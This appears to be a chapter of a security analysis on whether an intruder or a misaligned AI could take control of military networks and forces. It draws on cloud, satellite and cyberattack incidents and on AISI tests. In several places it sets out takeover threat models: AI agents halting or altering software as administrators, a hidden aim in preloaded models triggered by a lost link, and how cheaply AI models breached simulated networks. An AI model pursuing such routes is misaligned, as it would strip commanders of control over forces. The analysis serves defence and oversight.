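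The theft gave the hackers access to data. The Board describes an espionage operation against email, not control of Microsoft's machines or command over any forces, and the State Department said that the hackers had not reached its classified system. Access to email could still cause harm if a forged message from a minister's real account misled a general, though no such message is publicly known in this case. Another intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, came closer to administrative control because a different state's hackers got into source code and internal systems.

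### American escorts for engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who acted as intermediaries between the foreign engineers and the system.

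When an engineer in China took on a support request, an escort joined the engineer in an online meeting and entered the commands the engineer sent. At one contractor, a team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. The contractor advertised the job at a starting rate of $18 an hour and required a clearance but no particular technical skill. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system said the escorts "would have no idea" if a script with an innocent name did something malicious, though he thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

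Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal review checked requests for anything unsafe. This is accurate but incomplete, because an engineer has much of what direct access would give him when an unqualified escort pastes in his commands. The escort provides a witness and a recording, which are more useful for investigating sabotage than for stopping it.

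The arrangement therefore gave engineers indirect administrative access. It covered Levels 4 and 5, which include data that directly supports military operations but no classified data. DISA said that the Pentagon used escorts only in "select unclassified environments". There is no public evidence that an engineer misused the arrangement or that it gave anyone command over forces.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work the same month. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code, ProPublica reported. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government. But it did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China in the security plan it submitted in 2025, according to a copy ProPublica obtained.

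ProPublica reported that the Pentagon's revised rules of September 2025 barred staff based in China and admitted other foreigners only from "non-adversarial countries". The rules required their escorts to understand the technology they supervised and providers to log every command. In December the president signed a law that codified this ban and named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. The Pentagon did not respond when asked how its investigation and audit were going.

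DISA tightened the rules again in June 2026. InfusionPoints, a firm that sells help with compliance, explains in *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) that all provider staff with access to a system now count as administrators. At Levels 4 to 6 they need a background investigation, and an escort cannot replace it if they have electronic access.

Nobody can run a background investigation on an AI agent, and using one could easily recreate the weakness of the escort system. Suppose a cloud company lets an agent diagnose faults and write repair commands, and has an employee approve each command before it runs. The company could truthfully say that the agent has no direct access. But if the employee can't understand the commands, or receives too many to read, the agent is in the same position as the engineer in China. The requirement for qualified escorts would be worth extending to whoever supervises the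 agent.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the damage and warned that recovery would be slow. Amazon described structural damage and disrupted power in a statement that Fortune (2026) carried.

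Amazon divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that back each other up. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, along with core services for renting computers, storing files and running databases (Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported about 60 affected services. The strikes also disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

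Many customers had prepared for the loss of one zone, but TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed when two were lost at once. Only a copy in another region would have helped, and customers have to arrange that themselves. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* reports that the war disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again later in March, and that the company helped customers move to servers elsewhere in the world.

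The strikes disabled systems but gave Iran no access to data, administration or command. It is unclear whether they disabled anything military. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but it has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Amazon's list of regions approved for Pentagon data includes none in the Gulf, so the strikes probably did not affect classified regions.

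Ukraine's data survived because it was stored far from the war, whereas the data centres in the Gulf were within range. A military gains little protection from missiles by moving its systems into a commercial data centre near the front, because the building may be easier to find than a bunker and has no air defences of its own.

### What an administrator could do to the software above

Halting a program is the easiest thing for a provider's administrator to do, because he can switch off its machine without understanding the program or having an account on it. A provider can also do this as a matter of policy. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit used its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

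To alter a program, the administrator would have to change its files, insert code into an update or interfere with the program's memory while it runs. He has a good chance of succeeding if the provider holds the encryption keys and the military does not check that the program it runs is the version the developers signed. He could then mislead officers much as a misaligned AI inside Maven could.

Whether an administrator who controls the server could also give orders depends on where the software signs them. If an officer approves each order on his own device, which signs it with a key that never leaves the device, the administrator can delay or block orders but can't forge them. If the server signs orders on the officer's behalf, whoever controls the server may be able to sign them too. This design choice probably matters more than which company owns the data centre.

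Customer-held encryption keys protect stored data and any copies a provider's employee might make of it. They give much less protection once a program has decrypted the data to use it, and none against an administrator who only wants to halt the program. They also may not stop a thief with a signing key, because he can use it to pass as the owner, and the service will then decrypt the data for him.

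Having separate staff for each region limits how much one dishonest employee or stolen account can reach. It does not protect against a flawed update that goes to every region. It would also fail to protect a provider whose regions were all maintained by copies of one AI model with a hidden aim. It is not publicly known how much providers already use AI agents to run their classified regions. Such an agent's ordinary duties would include restarting machines, installing patches and moving programs, which would be enough to let it halt military software and perhaps alter it.

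Of these measures, only disconnection stops a remote administrator or agent from sending commands. Risks remain from updates, which a customer can inspect but rarely understands in full, and from any agent installed inside the disconnected system. To keep working if an employee, an AI or a drone halts the service, a unit needs a second copy of the software, hosted by another company or on its own computers, and practice in using that copy. DISA's plans for the successor to JWCC are a step towards this, since they include equipment that soldiers can carry or mount in vehicles and that keeps working with poor connections.

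## Viasat and the Army National Guard: intrusions that spread from one entry point

Whoever controls a cloud's management plane can stop many customers' programs from one place. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers used the management plane of Viasat's satellite internet service to knock tens of thousands of modems offline. Two years later, another group spent nine months in the network of one American state's Army National Guard and collected data about the Guard's networks in every other state. Neither group is known to have given an order to a military unit.

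### The attack on KA-SAT

KA-SAT is a satellite that brings broadband to homes and businesses across Europe. Viasat, an American company, bought the service in 2021, but a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat still ran its consumer network. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes the main events.

1. The attackers entered through a VPN appliance, a device that lets staff reach a company's internal network from outside. Someone had misconfigured it.
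2. They moved through the internal network to the segment from which operators manage the service. Security specialists call such progress from one machine to others lateral movement.
3. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, some modems in Ukraine flooded the network with traffic, which made it hard for others to stay connected. When engineers forced these modems offline, more joined in.
4. The attackers also sent management commands to a large number of modems at once, which overwrote key data in their memory. From about 04:15, modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over some 45 minutes.

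Viasat calls the commands "legitimate", meaning that the attackers used the network's own tools for managing its modems. The security firm SentinelOne soon identified a program, AcidRain, that probably did the erasing, and Viasat said this was consistent with its findings. Aerospace America reports that a Johns Hopkins University study and a researcher who examined one of the modems support Viasat's account of how the attackers got in. But examining a modem can't reveal much about an appliance elsewhere on the network, so the agreement is probably based partly on Viasat's own statement.

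The attack knocked most of the active modems in Ukraine offline, affecting several thousand customers there, and cut off tens of thousands of customers in other countries. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, but the turbines kept generating power. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed the attack to Russia in May 2022, though Viasat's overview does not identify an attacker.

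The attack's effect on Ukraine's army is less clear. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database kept by a NATO-accredited cyber centre in Estonia, cites a report of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. The phrase came from Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official. He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the army had used satellite links mainly as a backup to landlines, so the damage was smaller than his remark had suggested. Viasat says its directly managed government customers were unaffected. This could be true even if Ukrainian units lost their connections, because independent distributors sold the consumer service and Viasat did not usually deal with its users.

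The damage did not spread beyond one consumer partition. Aircraft and government customers whom Viasat managed directly used the same satellite but kept their service. This is some of the better public evidence that barriers can limit an intrusion, but the barrier was a partition within a connected network rather than incompatible equipment. It is also unclear whether the attackers tried to cross it.

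### From disabling modems to directing forces

The KA-SAT attack is probably the closest public example of one node commanding many devices. The attackers sent commands from a single management segment to modems in many countries, and the modems carried them out without anyone approving them locally. A support network that updates a fleet of drones has much the same structure.

But disabling is the easiest thing to do to many devices at once. The attackers could send every modem the same destructive command without knowing where it was or what its owner was doing, and they did not need a reply. Using 100 drones against an airfield would require sending them different orders, knowing which were armed and fuelled, and changing the plan when some were shot down.

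Directing a force also takes time. By the time engineers understood what was happening to KA-SAT, the attackers may already have done most of the damage, and they had no further use for the modems. An attacker directing drones has to keep his link to them working for hours, during which their owner can look for the link and cut it. The attacker would have much less of a disadvantage if the drones could finish their mission without further orders.

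A management plane is also limited to the commands its devices are built to accept. KA-SAT's management plane could change a modem's settings and erase its memory, but no command would have made the modem do anything useful to an army.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reports that many scholars consider the military effects of cyberattacks to have been small and reversible, though he adds that this may understate the value of stolen information. The KA-SAT attack fits that description fairly well, since a factory reset could restore the modems and the network was stable again within days. Replacing hardware took longer, and by 30 March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors. A reversible attack can still do lasting harm if it comes in the hours when a government most needs to communicate.

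Hackers have continued to attack management systems. In October 2026 researchers at Lumen, an American telecoms company, described how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had exploited previously unknown flaws in several products that companies use to manage networks and computers. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026), this spared the group the slow and noisy work of moving from machine to machine in search of administrators and important systems. Defenders often hope to notice an intruder during that stage. In several cases the hackers also erased or altered logs.

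### One state's Guard and data about all the others

Each American state has its own Army National Guard, a part-time force that the governor normally commands and the president can call into federal service. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government, "extensively compromised" one state's Guard network from March to December 2024, according to a June 2025 memo by Department of Homeland Security (DHS) analysts. The memo was based on a Pentagon report and did not name the state. China rejects the accusation, according to SAN's *'Salt Typhoon' hackers infiltrated National Guard, had 9 months of access*.

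Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a 'serious escalation,' experts warn* (2025) sets out what the hackers took:

- the network's configuration, and its data traffic with Guard networks in every other state and at least four territories;
- administrators' login details and network diagrams, which could help the group break into those other networks;
- a map of locations around the state, and personal information about its soldiers.

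The DHS analysts judged that the data could help the group hack Guard units in other states and many of the state agencies that work with them on cybersecurity. They had a precedent from early 2024, when Salt Typhoon stole configuration files from several government and infrastructure bodies. At least one of these files later helped the group break into a device at another federal agency. ITPro's *'All US forces must now assume their networks are compromised'* puts the wider theft at 1,462 configuration files from about 70 government and infrastructure entities.

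A further break-in could affect more than the Guard. In about 14 states, Guard units work with fusion centres, where federal, state and local officials share information about threats. In at least one state, the Guard also defends the state's networks. An intruder there could learn how the defenders work and perhaps what they know about him.

Officials have not said publicly whether Salt Typhoon used the data to enter a second state's network. The memo is inconsistent on this point, since it describes the compromise of one state's network but also refers to the group's success against Guard networks "nationwide". Officials at DHS and the National Guard Bureau told MeriTalk that the hackers had targeted several networks, which does not mean they got into them. The Bureau said that the attack had not stopped the Guard from carrying out its missions, and that the Bureau was still investigating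 the full scope. It is also unclear whether the hackers came in through GuardNet, the Guard's internal network. AT&T, which Salt Typhoon had already broken into, had a contract to modernise GuardNet.

The hackers could see a good deal, and an administrator's login might have let them disable or alter parts of a network, but this is not tasking authority, and no official has claimed that they could order soldiers to move. Protective fragmentation depends on each new network being a fresh obstacle to an attacker. The states had separate networks under separate administrators, but the data from one break-in may have made the next few dozen easier. If the Guard has since changed every exposed password and reconfigured the networks, that would restore much of the obstacle.

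Less is known about an intrusion early in 2026 into Cloud One, the cloud platform the Air Force uses for operations, logistics, maintenance records, weapons tracking and personnel data. Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the incident, who called it a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems. The source spoke anonymously and the government was still investigating, so this account is provisional.

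### What testers did to weapons

The Pentagon's own tests show whether an intruder could take control of a weapon, which espionage cases rarely reveal. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that testers routinely discovered serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development. The testers used fairly simple tools, and operators often failed to notice the intrusions. One team of two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

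Officials in charge of the weapons dismissed some results as unrealistic. GAO thought the tests were more likely to understate the problem, because testers had limited time and did not try everything a capable enemy would. GAO did not name the weapons, so outsiders can't check which side was right in a given case. The findings are old, but they are a strong reason to doubt that having its own separate system makes a weapon safe. They are much weaker evidence about whether control of one weapon would have led to control of others.

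Weapon programmes were slow to fix known vulnerabilities. One programme in GAO's review had corrected only one of 20 found in an earlier assessment. The Pentagon's test office said in its annual report for 2018 that some weaknesses found in earlier tests of the F-35 remained. In 2021 GAO credited the Pentagon with more testing and better access to experts, but some weapon contracts it reviewed still contained no cybersecurity requirements when awarded, which gave contractors little reason to fix vulnerabilities.

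Outsiders have since had less evidence. Starting with its annual report for 2021, the test office put some details in a restricted edition. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The most detailed public evidence from recent years is Chiulli's memo on the Army's NGC2 prototype. GAO's 2026 audit of that system contains no findings on its cybersecurity.

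### What AI systems can do inside a network

Few people have the skills of the testers GAO described. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how much of their work a model can do alone. Its best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). This takes 32 steps, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

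In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* records. A month later a newer version finished in six of ten. It also completed a simulated attack on industrial control equipment in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

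These networks were easy targets. AISI gave the models a foothold, built in a route to the goal, and left out defenders and defensive software. It also did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, in which it had not planted a route for the attacker. The simulated company has separate systems of accounts for its offices, administrators and researchers, along with encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The model starts without a login and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had done so in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older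 OpenAI model, failed every time, although it had nearly completed The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, perhaps for a single run. AISI had spent five months building the network.

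Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. No person or AI monitored the network or responded to the intrusion, and one important Windows protection was off. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. The test is therefore weaker evidence about crossing barriers than AISI intended. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that it saw no successful attacks by the model on fully hardened targets.

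AISI nevertheless regards its result as a minimum, because larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve on it. Such intrusions have also happened outside simulations. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations during security tests.

Zero Energy simulates a company's network, not a military one, so the result could overstate or understate the risk to armed forces. AISI warns that few companies still keep everything on their own premises, as its fictional one does, but armed forces often do. Military networks also contain a lot of old equipment, which is usually easier to attack and was missing from the simulation. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, but cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can break into any hardened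 organisation or evade a capable security team. His advice, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, includes taking old systems offline if their owners can't patch or monitor them, which deliberately creates some silos.

Suppose a force has 50 separate networks, each about as hard to take as Zero Energy, and an attacker can connect to all of them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per network, taking all 50 would require about $8,400 of computing. Copies of the model could attack the networks at the same time, so the effort of taking many separate systems would hardly be an obstacle.

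The risk of discovery would still offer some protection. If each intrusion had a 5% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, the attacker would have only about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of taking all 50 networks unnoticed. That protection depends on somebody watching each network and warning the rest. AISI plans tests with active monitoring and real-time response, which should give a better idea of how often a model would be caught.

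## Jamming and lost satellite links: whether war breaks the network apart again

An attacker who has broken into 50 networks still needs working links to the units on them. In a war the enemy jams radios, cuts cables, shoots down relay drones and strikes headquarters, so a force that trained as one network may have to fight in pieces. If so, a central AI is much less dangerous than the plans for CJADC2 suggest, because it can't command units that have lost their links. But this conclusion holds only if the failures are widespread and lasting, and if units without links stop serving the AI's goals.

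### How jamming breaks a data link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a receiver uses. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a drone's pilot and a jammer use equal power and similar antennas, a drone 10 km from its pilot and 1 km from the jammer receives jamming 100 times as strong as the pilot's signal. A drone on an attack flies away from its pilot and towards the enemy's jammers, so the link tends to fail close to the target.

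Radios can hop between frequencies to avoid jamming, and some drones unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them, which a jammer can't affect. An antenna that points up at a satellite picks up little noise from a jammer on the ground.

Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals come from about 20,000 km away and arrive very faint. A drone that loses them may drift off course or miss a target it knows only by coordinates. The enemy can also send stronger fake signals (spoofing), which may make the drone report a false position to the shared map. Some military radios use time signals from the same satellites to change frequency in step, so they may lose their data link when the signals are jammed.

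A slow link often survives. At 2,400 bits per second, a one-megabyte photograph takes about 56 minutes to send and live video is impossible, but an order of 200 characters takes less than a second. Telegraf's *Starshield снова ограничили* describes a similar limit in HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service that Ukrainian drones reportedly use. It can't carry good live video, but operators can still change a drone's route or target in flight. A hostile AI on such a link would have much less information about the battle, but it could still send orders.

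### Starlink's failures in 2022 and 2025

Ukraine's main satellite link is Starlink, the internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. It reached Ukraine within days of the invasion and replaced connections lost in the attack on Viasat. Russia has repeatedly tried to jam it, and Musk called resisting the jamming "a tough problem". But the worst interruptions on record came from inside the company or from its dealings with governments.

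A Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025) reported that around 30 September 2022, as Ukraine was retaking territory in the south, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people familiar with the order. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and long-range artillery struggled to aim. A Ukrainian official and a military adviser said this was why troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, though Ukraine later recaptured the town. One witness remembered the outage lasting several hours, while another remembered it lasting several days. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

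The better-known dispute over Crimea was a separate incident. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that he had switched off coverage there to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson then corrected his account, as Fortune (2023) reported.

On 24 July 2025 a failure in SpaceX's own software took Starlink down worldwide, including along the entire Ukrainian front, for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that crews flew combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Another commander said his unit had postponed several operations. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company gathers video from thousands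 of drone crews, said that a force practically cannot fight without the internet. Brovdi's account suggests that Dmitriev was exaggerating, since crews kept flying, but both men wanted Ukraine to depend less on a single system. Militarnyi's *Global Starlink Outage* reports that a later global outage also hit the whole front.

### The Russian army loses its terminals

SpaceX doesn't sell Starlink to Russia, but Russian units got terminals through middlemen. In January 2026 they began fitting them to large numbers of drones, which let Russia hit Ukrainian supply routes further behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukraine asked SpaceX for help.

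The first step was a speed limit above which a terminal lost its connection. The Insider puts the limit at 90 km/h and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) puts it at 72 km/h. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister announced a whitelist, under which only registered terminals would keep working. Ukrainian soldiers registered theirs through Delta.

Within days Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence minister, called the result a catastrophe for the enemy and said that all Russian command of troops had collapsed. Ateš, a pro-Ukrainian partisan group, claimed that Russian soldiers who didn't know each other's positions had killed 12 of their own men, and that Russian jammers were disrupting Russian backup radios. Some Russian bloggers described going back to paper maps and couriers with memory cards, according to tportal's *Paralizirano rusko zapovjedništvo*. Nobody appears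 to have independently verified these accounts.

Officers at the front were more cautious. A spokesman for one Ukrainian brigade said that Russian drone use in his sector was only slightly lower than usual and that the Russians had other means of communication. Another called the outage temporary relief (Lidovky.cz, *Výpadek Starlinku ochromil ruské velení. Čelí katastrofě, střílejí po sobě, tvrdí Ukrajinci*). A battalion's deputy commander said that Russian pilots now had to pass information by radio, which he could intercept (Post, 2026, *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*). A senior NATO official spoke of "somewhat of a command and control predicament" and linked it to Ukrainian gains in the south (The Moscow Times, 2026).

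The size of those gains is uncertain. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Recaptures 400 Sq Km of Territory* gives about 400 square kilometres, while The Insider gives just over 200. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) notes that some Ukrainian sources disputed whether Russia had ever held the towns in question. Neither total separates the effect of the cut-off from that of other events on the front.

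The episode supports part of the argument that war breaks the network apart. An army that relied on one network lost it within days, and its units had trouble working together. But they kept fighting, using fallback communications that were slower and easier to overhear.

### Speed caps on Ukraine's own drones

For drones, Ukraine uses Starshield, a military-grade version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts. On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began to lose their connection above 160 km/h, without warning. The threshold fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again the day after, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

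The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian corps measured Starlink dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds at 110–120 km/h. A drone at those speeds covers roughly 300 to 670 metres before the pilot regains control. Units lost drones and cancelled missions. ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026) reports that full speed returned on 24 October, with stable connections above 400 km/h.

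The Starlink speed cap returned on 10 November, but by the end of the month it reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory (TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026)). It barely affected troops with stationary terminals or crews of short-range drones, which use ordinary radio. It did most harm to interceptors and long-range strike drones, which need a satellite link while flying fast. Interceptors could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. In a post carried by Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky said that some strikes had got through as a result. Strike drones built for targets well behind the front had to fly at about half their usual speed, so a 200 km flight that used to take 38 minutes now takes 75, most of it within reach of Russian air defences.

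A pilot quoted in Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* said it now often takes more drones to hit a target, because many more are lost to connection failures or Russian fire. He gave no numbers and did not separate the two causes.

It is still unclear who ordered the caps that slowed Ukraine's drones, and two months into the dispute the Ukrainian government had not been able to find out. Musk wrote that limits on Starshield "are decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS" (the president) (KIOS, *Ukraine says Starlink is back to normal after disruptions*, 2026). The secretaries of state and defence denied any involvement. The Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint says that Musk ordered the October cap. According to Zelensky, SpaceX told Ukraine in November that there were no restrictions and that the trouble was technical, but he did not believe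 it (Cook, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026).

### What a network's owner can and cannot do

SpaceX could cut a force off from its network, but neither the company nor whoever instructed it sent a Ukrainian or Russian drone anywhere in these episodes. Like a cloud company's administrator, it can block orders but can't forge those that officers sign on their own devices.

A satellite operator can disable service selectively, by place, by speed and by terminal, which gives it some influence over what a force does. A speed cap that applies only over occupied territory leaves Ukraine better able to defend itself than to attack Russian supply lines. The operator makes a whole class of targets harder to hit without choosing any individual target. An AI that managed the satellites could do the same.

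The whitelist created a similar power on Ukraine's side, because anyone able to edit it could deliberately disconnect any brigade. Soldiers in one Ukrainian brigade lost their connection for a time partly because somebody had entered terminal numbers wrongly.

Ukraine has looked for alternatives to Starlink, but they all have drawbacks. Mint reports that mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another, need expensive equipment and often delay the video, while mobile phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam. HiSKY needs specialists on hand during a mission. Many Ukrainian drones also work only with SpaceX's services until the manufacturer reconfigures them. Telegraf reports a claim by Serhii Sternenko, who raises money for drones, that on one day in November no drone using Starlink reached one Russian drone base, but drones using another link did. This is one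 person's account of one target, but it shows why a second supplier is worth paying for even if its service is worse.

### A company cut off for six hours

Armed forces have four main ways to keep a unit working when its links fail. They can set up several paths for messages, so that a radio, a relay drone or a satellite can carry them. They can keep a copy of the shared data on the unit's own computers. Commanders can give orders as intent, stating the purpose and limits and leaving the method to the unit. Drones and other machines can carry software that finishes a task without further instructions.

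Suppose a company of 100 soldiers with eight drones is guarding a bridge. Its orders are to stop enemy vehicles from crossing before dawn, so that the rest of the brigade can withdraw.

- **22:00.** Jamming cuts every link to brigade headquarters. The platoons can still reach each other by short-range radio, and the company's computer has a copy of the map from two minutes earlier.
- **23:30.** A drone films three trucks approaching, and software on its control station marks them as hostile. The captain checks the video and orders a strike. He doesn't need to ask headquarters, because his orders already cover this.
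- **01:00.** Headquarters changes its plan, sends its own engineers to repair the bridge and orders the company to hold fire. The order doesn't arrive.
- **02:15.** A drone films vehicles on the bridge. The map shows no friendly troops nearby, so the software proposes a strike. The captain knows that the map is over four hours old, and that a truck at 30 km/h could have come more than 120 km in that time. He sends a drone closer and recognises the engineers.
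- **04:00.** The links return. The company's computer and the brigade's exchange the records each has missed, and the hold-fire order arrives three hours late.

Merging the two units' records at 04:00 is difficult. Each record carries its author and a version number, and good software produces the same merged map whatever order the records arrive in. But when two people have changed the same record, the software must keep one version or show both. The company recorded the bridge as clear at 23:30 and the brigade recorded engineers on it at 01:00. Here the later entry is right, but the person who made the latest entry isn't always the best informed. A false record planted in the company's computer during the night would also spread to the brigade at 04:00.

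These methods let the company do its job for six hours without a headquarters, as armed forces intend. Without the local map and the stated intent, the captain might have let the trucks cross while he waited for instructions.

### What the company carries with it

For those six hours nobody outside could send the company a false order. But the software that marked the trucks as hostile was already on the company's computers. Other companies would probably have received it in the same update, so a flaw or hidden aim in the software's model could affect all of them on the same night, even with every link down. A lost link would also be a convenient trigger for hidden behavior of the kind Anthropic tested, because software can easily detect it and headquarters can't see what happens next. There is no public sign that any military system contains such a trigger.

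A machine that has lost its link also can't be recalled. The engineers on the bridge survived because the captain looked again. If he had told the drones at 22:00 to attack any vehicle their software identified as an enemy, he and headquarters might not have been able to stop them in time. An attacker could also send a false order while the links work, then jam the links so that the drones' owners can't withdraw it.

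Designers can make permission to fire expire unless headquarters renews it. If permission lasts one hour, an enemy who jams the company for six hours disarms its autonomous weapons for five of them. If it lasts twelve hours, a drone with a false order could stay dangerous for up to twelve hours after its owners discover the problem, provided its fuel lasts. A short limit seems sensible near a capital in peacetime, and a longer one at the front, where the enemy is certain to jam. Someone then needs permission to change the limit, and that permission must also be protected.

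Preloaded software has a serious weakness for an attacker, because it acts on old information and its separate copies can't adjust to one another. A misaligned AI spread across cut-off units could do a lot of damage in one night, but it would struggle to coordinate them for the weeks it takes to hold a country. Jamming therefore remains an obstacle to sustained central command, but it also gives armed forces a strong reason to let onboard software make more decisions, which weakens the obstacle over time.

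### Peace, crisis and war

This argument applies only to a war against an enemy who jams. An AI or a group of officers trying to seize power at home may face no such enemy. In peacetime the network is most fully connected, updates reach every unit, and nobody is attacking the relays. Peacetime buyers also have little reason to pay for spare links. Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told Reuters that "in peacetime, you want the best product at the best price", whereas in wartime "you want redundancy".

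In peacetime, a country is protected mostly because crews still have to fuel and arm its weapons. In a war, many weapons are ready, but the links are poor. A crisis just before a war is probably the most dangerous time, because crews have loaded the weapons and the enemy hasn't yet started jamming. Officers would also expect unusual orders and have less time to question them.

A government could cut the links if it believed somebody had seized part of its force. SpaceX's action against Russian terminals in February suggests a network's owner can do this within days, and the Kherson case suggests it can be much quicker. Cutting the links would help only if the machines stop or return when they lose contact. Drones built to keep going through Russian or Chinese jamming would also keep going through their own government's.

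## Zero trust in the Pentagon: restoring barriers inside a connected network

Cutting links to stop an intruder also cuts off legitimate users. Zero trust is the Pentagon's attempt to put barriers back without disconnecting anything. In this security design, software checks the identity, device and need behind every request, wherever on the network it comes from. This can greatly reduce what an intruder gets from a stolen account, but it protects much less against a misaligned AI, which makes its requests from a valid account and for purposes that appear to fit its job.

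### How one request gets through

The older design puts a wall around the whole network. Users prove who they are at the wall and then have what the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* calls "free rein" inside. Suppose a supply clerk at a division headquarters wants to know how many shells a howitzer battery has left. She logs in once in the morning, and her laptop can then try to connect to any server on the network, including the one that holds the artillery's target list.

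On a zero trust network, her request for the stock record goes through several checks.

1. A gate in front of the ammunition server holds the request.
2. An identity service confirms who she is, for example from a smart card and a PIN.
3. Other software reports the state of her laptop, such as whether the Army issued it and whether it has the latest security updates.
4. A policy engine, the program that makes the decision, compares all this with its rules. One rule says that supply clerks in this division may read stock records from Army laptops.
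5. The gate lets her reach that record for a limited time. If she then asks for the target list, the checks start again and the policy engine refuses, because no rule allows it.

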